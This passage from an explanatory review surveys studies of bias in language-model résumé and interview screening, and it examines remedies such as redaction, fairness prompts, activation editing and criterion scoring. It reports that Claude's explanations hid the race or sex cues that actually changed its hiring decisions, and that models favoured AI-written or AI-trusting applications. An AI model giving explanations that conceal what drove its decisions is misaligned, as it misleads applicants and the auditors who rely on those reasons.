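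Both of these larger studies treated disability as a single category. If the differences between disabilities in the GPT-4 test are real, autistic or deaf applicants could face a much larger penalty than the 6% average.

Bias can also appear in what a model writes about an applicant. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about a candidate. Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one of eight kinds of harmful language, such as doubting the candidate's independence or valuing them mainly for diversity. The definitions are broad enough to count as harmful the remark that disabled people can be as productive as anyone else "with the right tools". The scores also measure language, not selection, so they cannot show how many candidates would miss out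 on a job. The study is more useful for its coverage of India, where some harms, such as tokenism, increased by 10% to 51% when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised caste or gender.

### Education

An applicant's school may be evidence of their training, so preferring some schools is not always unfair. That preference becomes a problem when the school adds nothing to the other evidence, or when it acts as a proxy for sex or race.

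Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, took 400 real pairs of résumés and American job descriptions from 40 occupational groups. They made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and school, using Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Twelve models rated how well each résumé matched the job on a scale from 1 to 10. To find which details affected the scores, the researchers used a form of regression that sets weak influences to exactly zero, and treated any influence that remained as a bias.

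By this measure, bias about schools was more widespread than bias about sex or race. It affected 40% of occupations for Llama 3.1, up from 20% for Llama 3. But the effects were very small in the better models. The average difference between Ivy League graduates and graduates of women's or historically Black colleges was at most 0.035 points on the ten-point scale for Llama 3.1, and at most 0.01 for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. These averages cover groups of occupations, so opposite biases in different jobs could partly cancel. Still, a difference this small would rarely change a decision unless two applicants were almost tied.

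The direction of the effect also varied. Llama 1 scored graduates of historically Black colleges up to 0.46 points higher than Ivy League graduates, but it was barely better than chance at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. By contrast, *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Puutio and Lin in which ChatGPT favoured elite education across 2,000 simulated applications. Facchini found a similar preference when models assessed startup founders. Several studies have found that a person's school influences models' judgements, but they disagree about how much. In hiring, the best-measured effects in capable models are small.

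### Interview answers from India and Britain

In their own experiment, Rao and colleagues recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland answering five general interview questions on video. Software transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names of people, cities and organisations with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 on several measures. GPT-4o's median hireability score was 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 3.25 for the UK and Irish ones. Both models also rated the Indian transcripts lower for overall impression and storytelling.

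To explain the gap, Rao and colleagues measured vocabulary, sentence length, ease of reading, and the use of hedging and assertive words. Long sentences and very simple language lowered the scores, while hedging made no clear difference. But after they adjusted for all these features, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. The researchers suggest that the models are biased toward Western ways of speaking.

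A difference in experience is at least as plausible an explanation. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, whereas half of the British group were 30 or older. Someone with ten years of work experience has more to say about leadership or a difficult colleague, which could explain why the gap was widest for storytelling. The British participants were also all native English speakers. A fairer comparison would use groups matched on age and work history, with interviewers from both countries rating the same transcripts.

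The study shows that an audit based only on names can miss a gap in scores. Rao and colleagues added names to 50 of the Indian transcripts, varying the sex, region and caste that the names suggested, and found no robust effect on GPT-4o's scores, even though the same model scored Indian transcripts well below British ones. The interview result comes from two models and one pair of countries. Research on dialect prejudice makes a bias against unfamiliar speech more plausible, but it did not test Indian English.

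#### Errors in transcription

Speech recognition errors can also disadvantage applicants in automated interviews. If the software drops the word "not" or garbles a technical term, the language model scores an answer the applicant never gave. Rao and colleagues transcribed interviews with OpenAI's Whisper, and they warn that such systems can be less accurate for non-Western accents. They checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors were in names, which were replaced with placeholders. Smaller errors may have remained, particularly in the Indian transcripts.

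That check limits one explanation for the score gap, but it does not measure how many points applicants lose because of an accent. To find out, researchers could have people correct the transcripts, then have the model score the original and corrected versions. Deaf applicants whose speech the software cannot transcribe face the same risk, possibly a more severe one, but the study did not test this. They are a small share of applicants, so an accurate overall average would reveal little about them.

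### Models' preference for their own writing

Employers' models may also respond to whether an applicant used AI to write the application. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The same model then read only the two summaries, its own and the person's, and picked the stronger. The researchers measured its preference as:

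self-preference = share of choices for its own summary − share of choices for the human summary

After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, GPT-4o picked its own summary over a person's about 91% of the time, a gap of 82 percentage points (91 − 9). The gap was at least 67 points for the other four large models. The models also chose their own summaries in cases where human readers preferred the person's.

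Much of this may be a preference for machine-written prose in general. When Xu and colleagues compared summaries by two different models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own and Llama 3.3 showed little preference. Applicants who write without AI face the same penalty whatever the cause. But if models favour each other's prose, applicants can avoid the penalty by using any good model, even if they don't know which one the employer uses.

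To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues had models choose four finalists from ten résumés. Five people each had two résumés in the pool, one written by a human and one by AI. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61, and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's preference to 30. Random votes would have achieved most of that reduction. If the two extra voters had tossed coins, they would have overruled GPT-4o a quarter of the time and cut its preference to 41 points, but they would also have overruled it when it was right about which applicant was better.

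A later test with newer models found much smaller effects. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they were given only the letter, the best-liked model's letters gained 0.45 points on average. When they were also given the CV, the gain fell to 0.12. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters most, by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own. Most of the differences came from measurable features of the writing, especially how closely a letter matched the job advertisement.

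Small differences can still change a shortlist. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the choice of model, on top of about two who would have lost them anyway through variation in the scores. Pagan and colleagues argue that this harms applicants who cannot pay for better models. That may overstate the problem, since several companies offer models larger than Llama 3.1 8B for free.

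Pagan and colleagues tested no letters written by people, so the smaller effects they found do not show that newer models have stopped penalising human writing. Their evaluators also scored applications one at a time, while Xu and colleagues used forced choices, so the results are not directly comparable.

An applicant's opinions about AI can also affect how models judge them. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared résumés that expressed different attitudes to AI, and most models preferred the trusting and neutral versions to the sceptical one. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight, which many employers would consider strengths.

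## Does hiding identity or asking for fairness remove bias?

After an employer deletes an applicant's name, the application still includes their school, awards and writing style. An employer who still wants one overall judgement of each applicant can delete more of these details or instruct the model to ignore them. Someone with access to the model's internal calculations can also change how it represents race and sex.

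### What redaction leaves behind

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested redaction in Singapore. They collected 100 local job descriptions, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and had a language model write one résumé for each with no name or other sign of identity. They then made 40 versions of each résumé, 4,000 in all, by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They used five versions of this section for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). For example, one version for Chinese men listed Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteer electronics repair and building computers, while one for Indian women listed Tamil, classical Indian dance, teaching dance to girls and sewing traditional outfits.

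The researchers first asked models to guess applicants' ethnicity and sex. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most members of a group and rarely puts other people in it. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex. Singaporean professionals did about as well.

Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, but not sex. Adding activities raised its F1 for sex from 0.474 to 0.774, and adding volunteering and hobbies raised it to 0.980. Deleting the languages might not hide ethnicity from a model, since volunteering at a mosque would still be a strong clue. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the models could identify ethnicity from the other details without the languages.

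Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged the résumés. In one test they compared each version with the original résumé, which lacked the extra section, and in another they scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests, and Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. The order was fairly consistent across models, but the differences were modest. For jobs that neither sex dominates, the Chinese versions beat the original résumé 64.8% of the time, the Caucasian versions 60.8%, the Malay versions 59.3% and the Indian versions 58.0%.

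An employer might reasonably see some of these details as qualifications, since a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues reply that the ethnic groups ranked in much the same order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also ran a smaller test with four models in which the résumés differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with all four. Its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini.

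This answers the objection well for robotics clubs, but less well for languages. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help an employee deal with customers even if the job description doesn't list it. The résumés were also artificial and the details deliberately stereotypical, so the experiment shows that models can react to such details, but not how often real applicants lose jobs because of them.

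When the models scored résumés separately, the male versions ranked higher in all four ethnic groups, whereas most chat models since 2024 have slightly favoured women's names in name-swap audits. Post-training may have changed how models respond to names but not to hobbies, or the men's hobbies may have looked more useful for work.

In this experiment, an employer could solve the problem by deleting the whole extra section. Real résumés are harder to anonymize because the work history, education and writing also contain clues to identity. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, for example, part of the gap between men and women came from masculine and feminine wording, which ordinary redaction would leave in place. Researchers have also predicted gender from redacted admissions files.

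### Anonymous résumés in France

Redaction can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French programme in which the public employment service removed identities from applicants' résumés before sending them to employers. Human recruiters made all the decisions.

France passed a law in 2006 requiring anonymous résumés at firms with more than 50 employees, but never enforced it. In 2009 the employment service began a voluntary trial instead. Of the firms invited, 62% agreed to take part, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network to which the three economists belong. For each vacancy, an employment agent chose suitable applicants. The researchers then decided at random whether the firm received ordinary résumés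 or ones without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

Applicants counted as belonging to a minority if they or their parents were immigrants, or if they lived in a deprived neighbourhood. The interview rate for these applicants was 2.4 percentage points lower than for others with ordinary résumés, and about 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity mainly changed who got them.

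Part of the explanation is that the firms that volunteered were more likely than those that declined to interview and hire minority applicants when they could see names. The volunteering firms also gave less weight to gaps in work history and other negative signals when the applicant belonged to a minority.

Suppose an employer takes ten points off an application for a year out of work, but only four if the applicant lives in an area with few jobs. If anonymizing the application removes the address, that applicant loses ten points. The employer then applies the same rule to every résumé, but the rule lowers minority applicants' scores more on average because more of them have such gaps. In legal terms, anonymity removed disparate treatment that had helped these applicants and left them exposed to disparate impact.

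The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. But J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains that a compulsory scheme might have had a different effect, because it would also have covered the firms that declined to take part. Hiding names could help at a firm that rejects people because of their names.

Something similar could happen when an employer redacts applications for a language model. Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models gave women and Black applicants more credit than others for the same skills and work experience. Redaction would remove that advantage, which could lower these applicants' interview rates. Gao and colleagues would still consider this an improvement, because they argue that a screener favouring either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

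### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt is easy, and early results were encouraging. Two 2023 studies, one by Tamkin and colleagues and one by Veldanda and colleagues, found that simple instructions not to discriminate greatly reduced differences by race and sex. The disability instructions that Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 also helped.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. They put Black and white, male and female names on real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The simplest reminded the models that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly told them not to favour or penalise historically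 disadvantaged groups.

With a simple prompt, the racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the text from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with a single instruction. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white candidates or women over men.

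The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, so that language does not seem to explain them. Part of the explanation may be that the realistic prompts made some models much stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. A model that accepts almost everyone has few chances to show a preference. By the formula used earlier for ambiguous evidence, a lean that produces a 2-point gap at an 87% acceptance rate would produce a gap of about 4 points at 40%. Strictness therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the increase to 11 points. The small gaps in the simple test also did not prove that the instructions had removed the preference, since the high acceptance rate could have hidden part of it.

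The study covers one field of work, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Gao and colleagues used real job advertisements and found much smaller gaps in most models, so realistic material does not always produce large gaps. Still, an employer cannot assume that an instruction will work in its own system because it worked in a simple test.

#### Judging as if the model didn't know

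Instructions can also change decisions in ways that don't show up in group averages. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. It presented each decision in eight versions, for men and women of four races, and in a ninth that mentioned neither race nor sex. The model's answer to the ninth version showed what it would decide without knowing the person's race or sex.

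The researchers measured each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The table shows the average distance between the answers with and without information about race and sex. Zero would mean the information made no difference.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
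| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 is enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, although it might not change an answer whose probability was already close to 0% or 100%. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy in the same conversation, the differences by race and sex were no longer significant, but the answers remained far from the blind ones.

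Some of this distance reflects a general change in leniency. For instance, both models became more likely to answer yes overall when told to ignore race and gender. This could change how many people an employer interviews, though it is not discrimination in itself. In some scenarios, an instruction also reversed the direction of the bias. GPT-4.1 favoured men for a scholarship by default, but favoured women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and sex.

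Christian and Mazor found that it works better to let the model send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself. The copy cannot react to a stated race or sex that has been removed, though it could still react to proxies. But the models used this option in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when they were simply told not to discriminate. They also sometimes left in pronouns such as "she". This method is a form of redaction and has the same limits. An employer would do better to redact every application before the model receives it.

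Instructions to be fair can also fail when bias operates through a proxy. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) examined mortgage decisions by four models, using the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race. No instruction reduced the disparities in all four models, and some increased them. Incentives may work better than instructions, as the diversity bonus did in the hiring game.

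### Asking for reasons

Asking a model to explain its judgement before giving it is not a dependable remedy for bias. Tan and colleagues asked models for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict or score. On average, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points when models compared two résumés, and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in how often each group got the top score. These increases are too small and inconsistent to show that explanations make models more biased. In the comparisons, the gap grew for nine models and shrank for the other nine.

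Karvonen and Marks found that the gaps that had appeared with Meta's company description disappeared when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to reason before answering. The gaps came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gerszberg and colleagues found that requiring a reason can also make a model stricter, which complicates any comparison of gaps with and without reasons.

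The model's explanations don't reliably reveal bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either one. In one example, the résumé described a long career in military and government IT. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model treated the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, it cited the lack of experience at modern technology companies and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who hadn't seen the other.

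An auditor can therefore detect this kind of bias only by changing the application and checking whether the decision changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this check. The software proposes details that might influence a model, varies them, and tests whether they change its decisions without appearing in its reasoning.

Instructions about fairness can change the reasons in a model's explanations. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations originally cited credit history equally often regardless of the neighbourhood's racial make-up. When the model was told to ignore neighbourhood demographics, they cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations of state and group. For Asian neighbourhoods in Illinois, for example, they cited it in 56.8% of cases, compared with 44.3% for the matching versions. Applicants who received those explanations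 might try to fix a credit problem that had little to do with the decision.

### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and sex at all. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an activation. If the activations for text about Black people and white people differ consistently, the difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction that represents race. Researchers can then edit the activations to make every applicant neutral along that direction.

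The method has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for race and sex in each layer:

1. Run the model on short invented texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people, and calculate the average activation for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual variation, so that naturally volatile numbers don't dominate, then scale the whole list to length 1. The result is the direction, u.
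3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The midpoint between the two results is the neutral value, b.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, measure how far each activation v lies along u, written v · u, and move it to the neutral value:

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

For example, suppose an activation had only two numbers, which varied equally, and the group averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2). Their difference is (4, 0), so the direction u is (1, 0). The group averages along u are 5 and 1, so the neutral value is their midpoint, 3. The edit would change an activation of (4.6, 7) to (3, 7). The second number, which might represent work experience, would stay the same.

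A simpler edit sets the position along u to zero. This worked for two of the models, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value a model normally produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two typical values.

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four models whose internal numbers are open to researchers. It reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, and to less than 1 in most. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college or a mostly white university, although the researchers had derived the directions from different texts. This is good evidence that the edit changes how the models represent race, and not just how they react to particular names.

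To measure any harm to the models' performance, the researchers gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the edit. They also recorded how often the models recommended an interview when the prompt contained realistic company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
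| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except for Gemma 3 12B. The changes in interview rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Even if the model had started with 12-point gaps for both race and sex, and the edit had raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by only 12 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient. An employer who noticed this could correct for it by raising the cut-off.

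Other research on internal edits gives mixed support. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan that removed representations of race from two smaller models. The edit cut bias by about half but transferred poorly to prompts with a different format. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* pushed activations along a direction that represents expertise. This noticeably changed hiring rates in every model, which supports the assumption that a single direction can influence a hiring decision. But the models already hired the demographic groups at similar rates, so the experiment could not show whether such an edit removes a gap.

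A model may also represent race or sex in more complicated ways than a single direction can capture. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a stricter test, where researchers train a separate program to guess the hidden characteristic from the edited numbers. If the program succeeds, the edit has left behind information that the model might still use.

Employers who use a closed model through its provider's website or programming interface generally can't make such edits. An edit also covers only characteristics for which someone has found a direction, and Karvonen and Marks did not test age or disability. Wang and colleagues found that post-training had changed how a large Olmo 3 model represents all three groups they studied. In the final layer, the changes raised the chance of hiring for women and Black applicants but lowered it for disabled applicants. Neutralising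 race and sex would not address the penalty for disability. A single direction for disability might not be enough either, if models treat different disabilities differently.

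## Does restricting a model to verifiable criteria reduce bias?

An employer can limit what it asks the model to do, which redaction, fairness instructions and edits to the model's activations don't change. If the model only copies facts from a résumé and a fixed rule turns them into a score, two applicants with the same facts should get the same score whatever their names. But a prompt can mention criteria without restricting the model to them, and how much bias can enter depends on which decisions the model still makes.

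### Three ways to use criteria

Suppose an employer hiring a payroll clerk asks for payroll experience, a bookkeeping qualification and skill with spreadsheets. Nadia Rahman's résumé shows 20 months of payroll work at a hotel, a year out of work, then seven months of "wages administration" at a builders' merchant. She has a bookkeeping certificate and "prepared monthly pay reports", but she doesn't name any software. An auditor also submits the same résumé under the name Emma Clarke.

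The loosest design lists the three criteria in the prompt but still asks for one score out of ten. Suppose the model gives Nadia 6 and Emma 7. The prompt didn't specify how much each criterion counts, so the model may have given more weight to experience for one candidate and to the certificate for the other. It may also have marked Nadia down for her year out of work, which isn't on the list. Each score is still a holistic judgement, and nobody can tell from the two scores why they differ.

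Criterion scoring asks for a separate score on each item, and the employer decides beforehand how to combine them. Say each score runs from 0 to 5, and experience counts for 50% of the total, the qualification for 30% and spreadsheets for 20%. If Nadia scores 3, 4 and 2, her total is:

0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.1

If the model gives Emma 4, 4 and 3, her total is 3.8. The weights are now the same for both candidates, and the year out of work matters only if it affects one of the three scores. But 27 months of experience could reasonably earn a 3 or a 4, and the model has to guess whether someone who prepared pay reports used a spreadsheet. A model biased towards Emma could decide both questions in her favour.

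When the model is used for fact extraction, it copies out each job title with its dates, each qualification and any spreadsheet program that the résumé names. A short program then applies a fixed rule, for instance one point for each full year of payroll work up to five, two points for a bookkeeping qualification and one for a named spreadsheet program. Both versions of the résumé contain 27 months of payroll work, so both get 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. The name can change the score only by changing what the model extracts. If the model counts "wages administration" as payroll work for Emma but not for Nadia, it credits Nadia with only 20 months and she gets 3 points. If she sees the extracted facts, she can point out that the software missed a job, which she couldn't do if she saw only an overall score of 6 out of 10.

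Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, adapt three terms from education for such designs. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric contains only yes-or-no questions. Criterion scoring is analytic, and fact extraction is closest to atomic. However, an atomic question can still call for an opinion, such as whether a cover letter is persuasive.

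Splitting a verdict into parts does not in itself remove bias. If w is the weight of each item and g is the gap between two groups on it, the gap in the total is:

total gap = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃

Criterion scoring puts Emma 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.7 points, ahead of Nadia. If the model had favoured Emma by the same amount on every item, her total lead would have been that same amount, because the weights add up to one. Adding more items averages out random errors but not a bias that all the items share. Criterion scoring therefore reduces bias only if the model is less biased when it answers narrow questions, or if the employer gives most of the weight to items that leave little to judgement.

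### Committing to criteria in advance

When people choose their criteria after seeing the applicants, prejudice can influence the choice. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some of the applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants saw the same strengths in men and women with the same file, but favoured the man by treating whatever strengths he had as the ones the job required. When the job was professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women.

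In a further experiment, some participants committed to criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the preference for the man disappeared. This is good evidence that shifting criteria caused the discrimination, although the applicants were hypothetical. The experiment also covers only one way prejudice can enter, because someone who has already decided how much each criterion counts can still judge the same career more generously for one applicant than for another.

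A model that has a list of criteria but isn't told how much each one counts can shift its criteria too. In Karvonen and Marks' test, for example, Claude judged the same military IT career by its transferable skills when the candidate had one name and by its gaps when the candidate had another.

Employers have long used structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a scale set in advance. Huffcutt and Roth (1998), in *Racial Group Differences in Employment Interview Evaluations*, combined 31 studies and found that interviewers rated Black and Hispanic applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than white applicants. The gaps were smaller on average in highly structured interviews than in loosely structured ones. Roth and other colleagues argued in 2002 that the gaps in structured interviews may be larger than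 this research suggested, because earlier screening had removed many weaker applicants, leaving the rest more alike.

McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010) studied nearly 20,000 applicants for a managerial job, in *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* An applicant's race and sex did not predict their interview ratings, and neither did sharing the interviewer's race or sex.

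These studies compared real applicants, so a gap in ratings doesn't prove bias. A smaller gap in structured interviews doesn't prove there was less bias either, because those interviews may test different abilities. Together with the experiment on police chiefs, the studies make it likely that structure reduces prejudice in people. They are weaker evidence about models, which often favour different groups from those people favour.

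### Listing criteria but asking for one score

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at Eightfold, which sells hiring software, tested this design on about 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). Their software first removed names and other personal details. They then prompted nine general-purpose models with six criteria, such as relevant skills, seniority and education, and told them to reason step by step and not to judge anyone by race, gender or other protected attributes. Each model gave a final score, and the researchers counted an applicant as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

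The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.640 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.809 for DeepSeek R1, and eight of the nine models fell below the four-fifths threshold. The gaps between men and women were smaller, with ratios from 0.850 to 0.997. For Eightfold's own product, Match Score, the lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957, and it also predicted more accurately which applicants had succeeded.

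These ratios do not isolate the effect of race, because the applicants had different qualifications and applied for different jobs. The lowest ratio can also mislead readers about who gained. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of white applicants, 65.9% of Black applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants. Its lowest ratio, between Native American and Asian applicants, was 0.774, but the ratio between Black and white applicants was 0.96.

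The comparison with Match Score needs particular caution because Eightfold has an interest in the result. "Success" meant that an employer had, for example, invited the applicant to an on-site interview or made an offer. The data came from an audit of Eightfold's own system, so if recruiters had seen its scores when they made those decisions, the test would have favoured the product. Anzenberg and colleagues also did not run the models without the six criteria, so it is unclear whether the criteria narrowed or widened the gaps. Their results do show that an employer can list job-related criteria, hide names and forbid discrimination, and still get very unequal selection rates.

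In an audit of teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues told the models to base their hiring ratings on three narrower ratings, for professionalism, experience and fit. The hiring ratings still slightly favoured women and minority applicants. If narrow questions leave less room for bias, the gap between groups should have been smaller for experience than for fit. The supplement reports gaps only for the final hiring rating, so it doesn't show whether it was. The models had already produced the other three ratings, so checking would require a new analysis but no new experiment.

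#### The same fact with a different weight

An overall score can also hide differences in how a model uses each fact. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested this at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They made 10,800 profiles of web developers, covering every combination of the attributes they varied, such as skills, experience, daily rate and reputation. The names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, which made 172,800 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model in use at Malt, rated the probability of hiring for each pair on a ten-point scale. The prompt listed no criteria, but the profiles set out the facts under fixed headings.

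On average the names made almost no difference. A woman's name added 0.002 points and an Arabic name 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. Falling short of the project's required experience lowered the score by 2.25 points.

These averages combined small effects in opposite directions. When a profile matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for applicants with Arabic names, so among inexperienced applicants, they scored 0.045 points higher than the others. The penalty for having no completed projects on the platform was 0.068 points larger for applicants with Arabic names, so among applicants with no completed projects, they scored 0.094 points lower. Women were penalized more than men for charging less than the client's budget, but less for lacking experience.

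Gemini sometimes explained a penalty for low rates by suggesting that a low rate might indicate limited experience, even though each profile stated the person's experience. Stereotypes can easily influence this kind of inference, because the model is guessing at the person's experience instead of using what the profile states.

The effects were tiny compared with the scores' standard deviation of 1.3 points, so they would rarely have changed a decision by themselves. But they were not negligible in every version of the test. Names had a larger effect when the model ranked three profiles together. In a second occupation, writing web content for search engines, women's names significantly lowered the average score, although most freelancers in that field on Malt are women. The experiment tested only one model, which Google has since replaced with newer ones.

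Listing criteria without fixing their weights would not prevent bias. There is no good evidence that restricting a model to verifiable criteria reduces bias compared with simply asking it for a verdict, and an employer who uses this design should audit it as they would a holistic judgement.

### Scoring each criterion separately

In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo and eight students score 736 real résumés on work experience, skills, education and certifications. Scores ran from 1 (far below the job's minimum requirements) to 5 (far above them). Four students scored each résumé, and in a check, the students' scores agreed closely with those of three industry experts.

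Vaishampayan and colleagues then compared average scores for Asian, Black, Hispanic and multiracial applicants with those for white applicants, and for men with those for women. This gave 20 comparisons across the four criteria. GPT-4's gap was larger than the humans' in 11 of them and smaller in nine, but only three of these differences were statistically reliable. The humans had wider gaps between Asian and white applicants on work experience and certifications. GPT-4 had a wider gap between men and women on certifications, at 0.38 standard deviations compared with 0.03 for the humans.

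The results do not show that GPT-4 was fairer overall. Since these were real applicants, some of the gaps may reflect real differences in their qualifications. The researchers also did not ask GPT-4 for an overall verdict, so the study can't show whether separate scores reduced its bias.

The study is more informative about how judgement affects the scores. When GPT-4's and the humans' scores differed by at least two points, Vaishampayan and colleagues looked for the reason and recorded 595 instances. In 415 of them (70%), GPT-4 and the humans had used the scale differently. For example, if a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, the humans gave a 3 because the applicant met the requirement, while GPT-4 gave a 1. This might help explain the gap between men and women on certifications if one sex listed certificates more often, but the researchers did not test that.

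In another 31 instances, GPT-4 credited or marked down applicants based on something the résumé did not state. For a job that required Word and Excel, it gave an applicant 4 out of 5 for skills, assuming that someone with five years as a project manager would know both. That may well have been true, but a model can make such assumptions more readily for some groups than for others.

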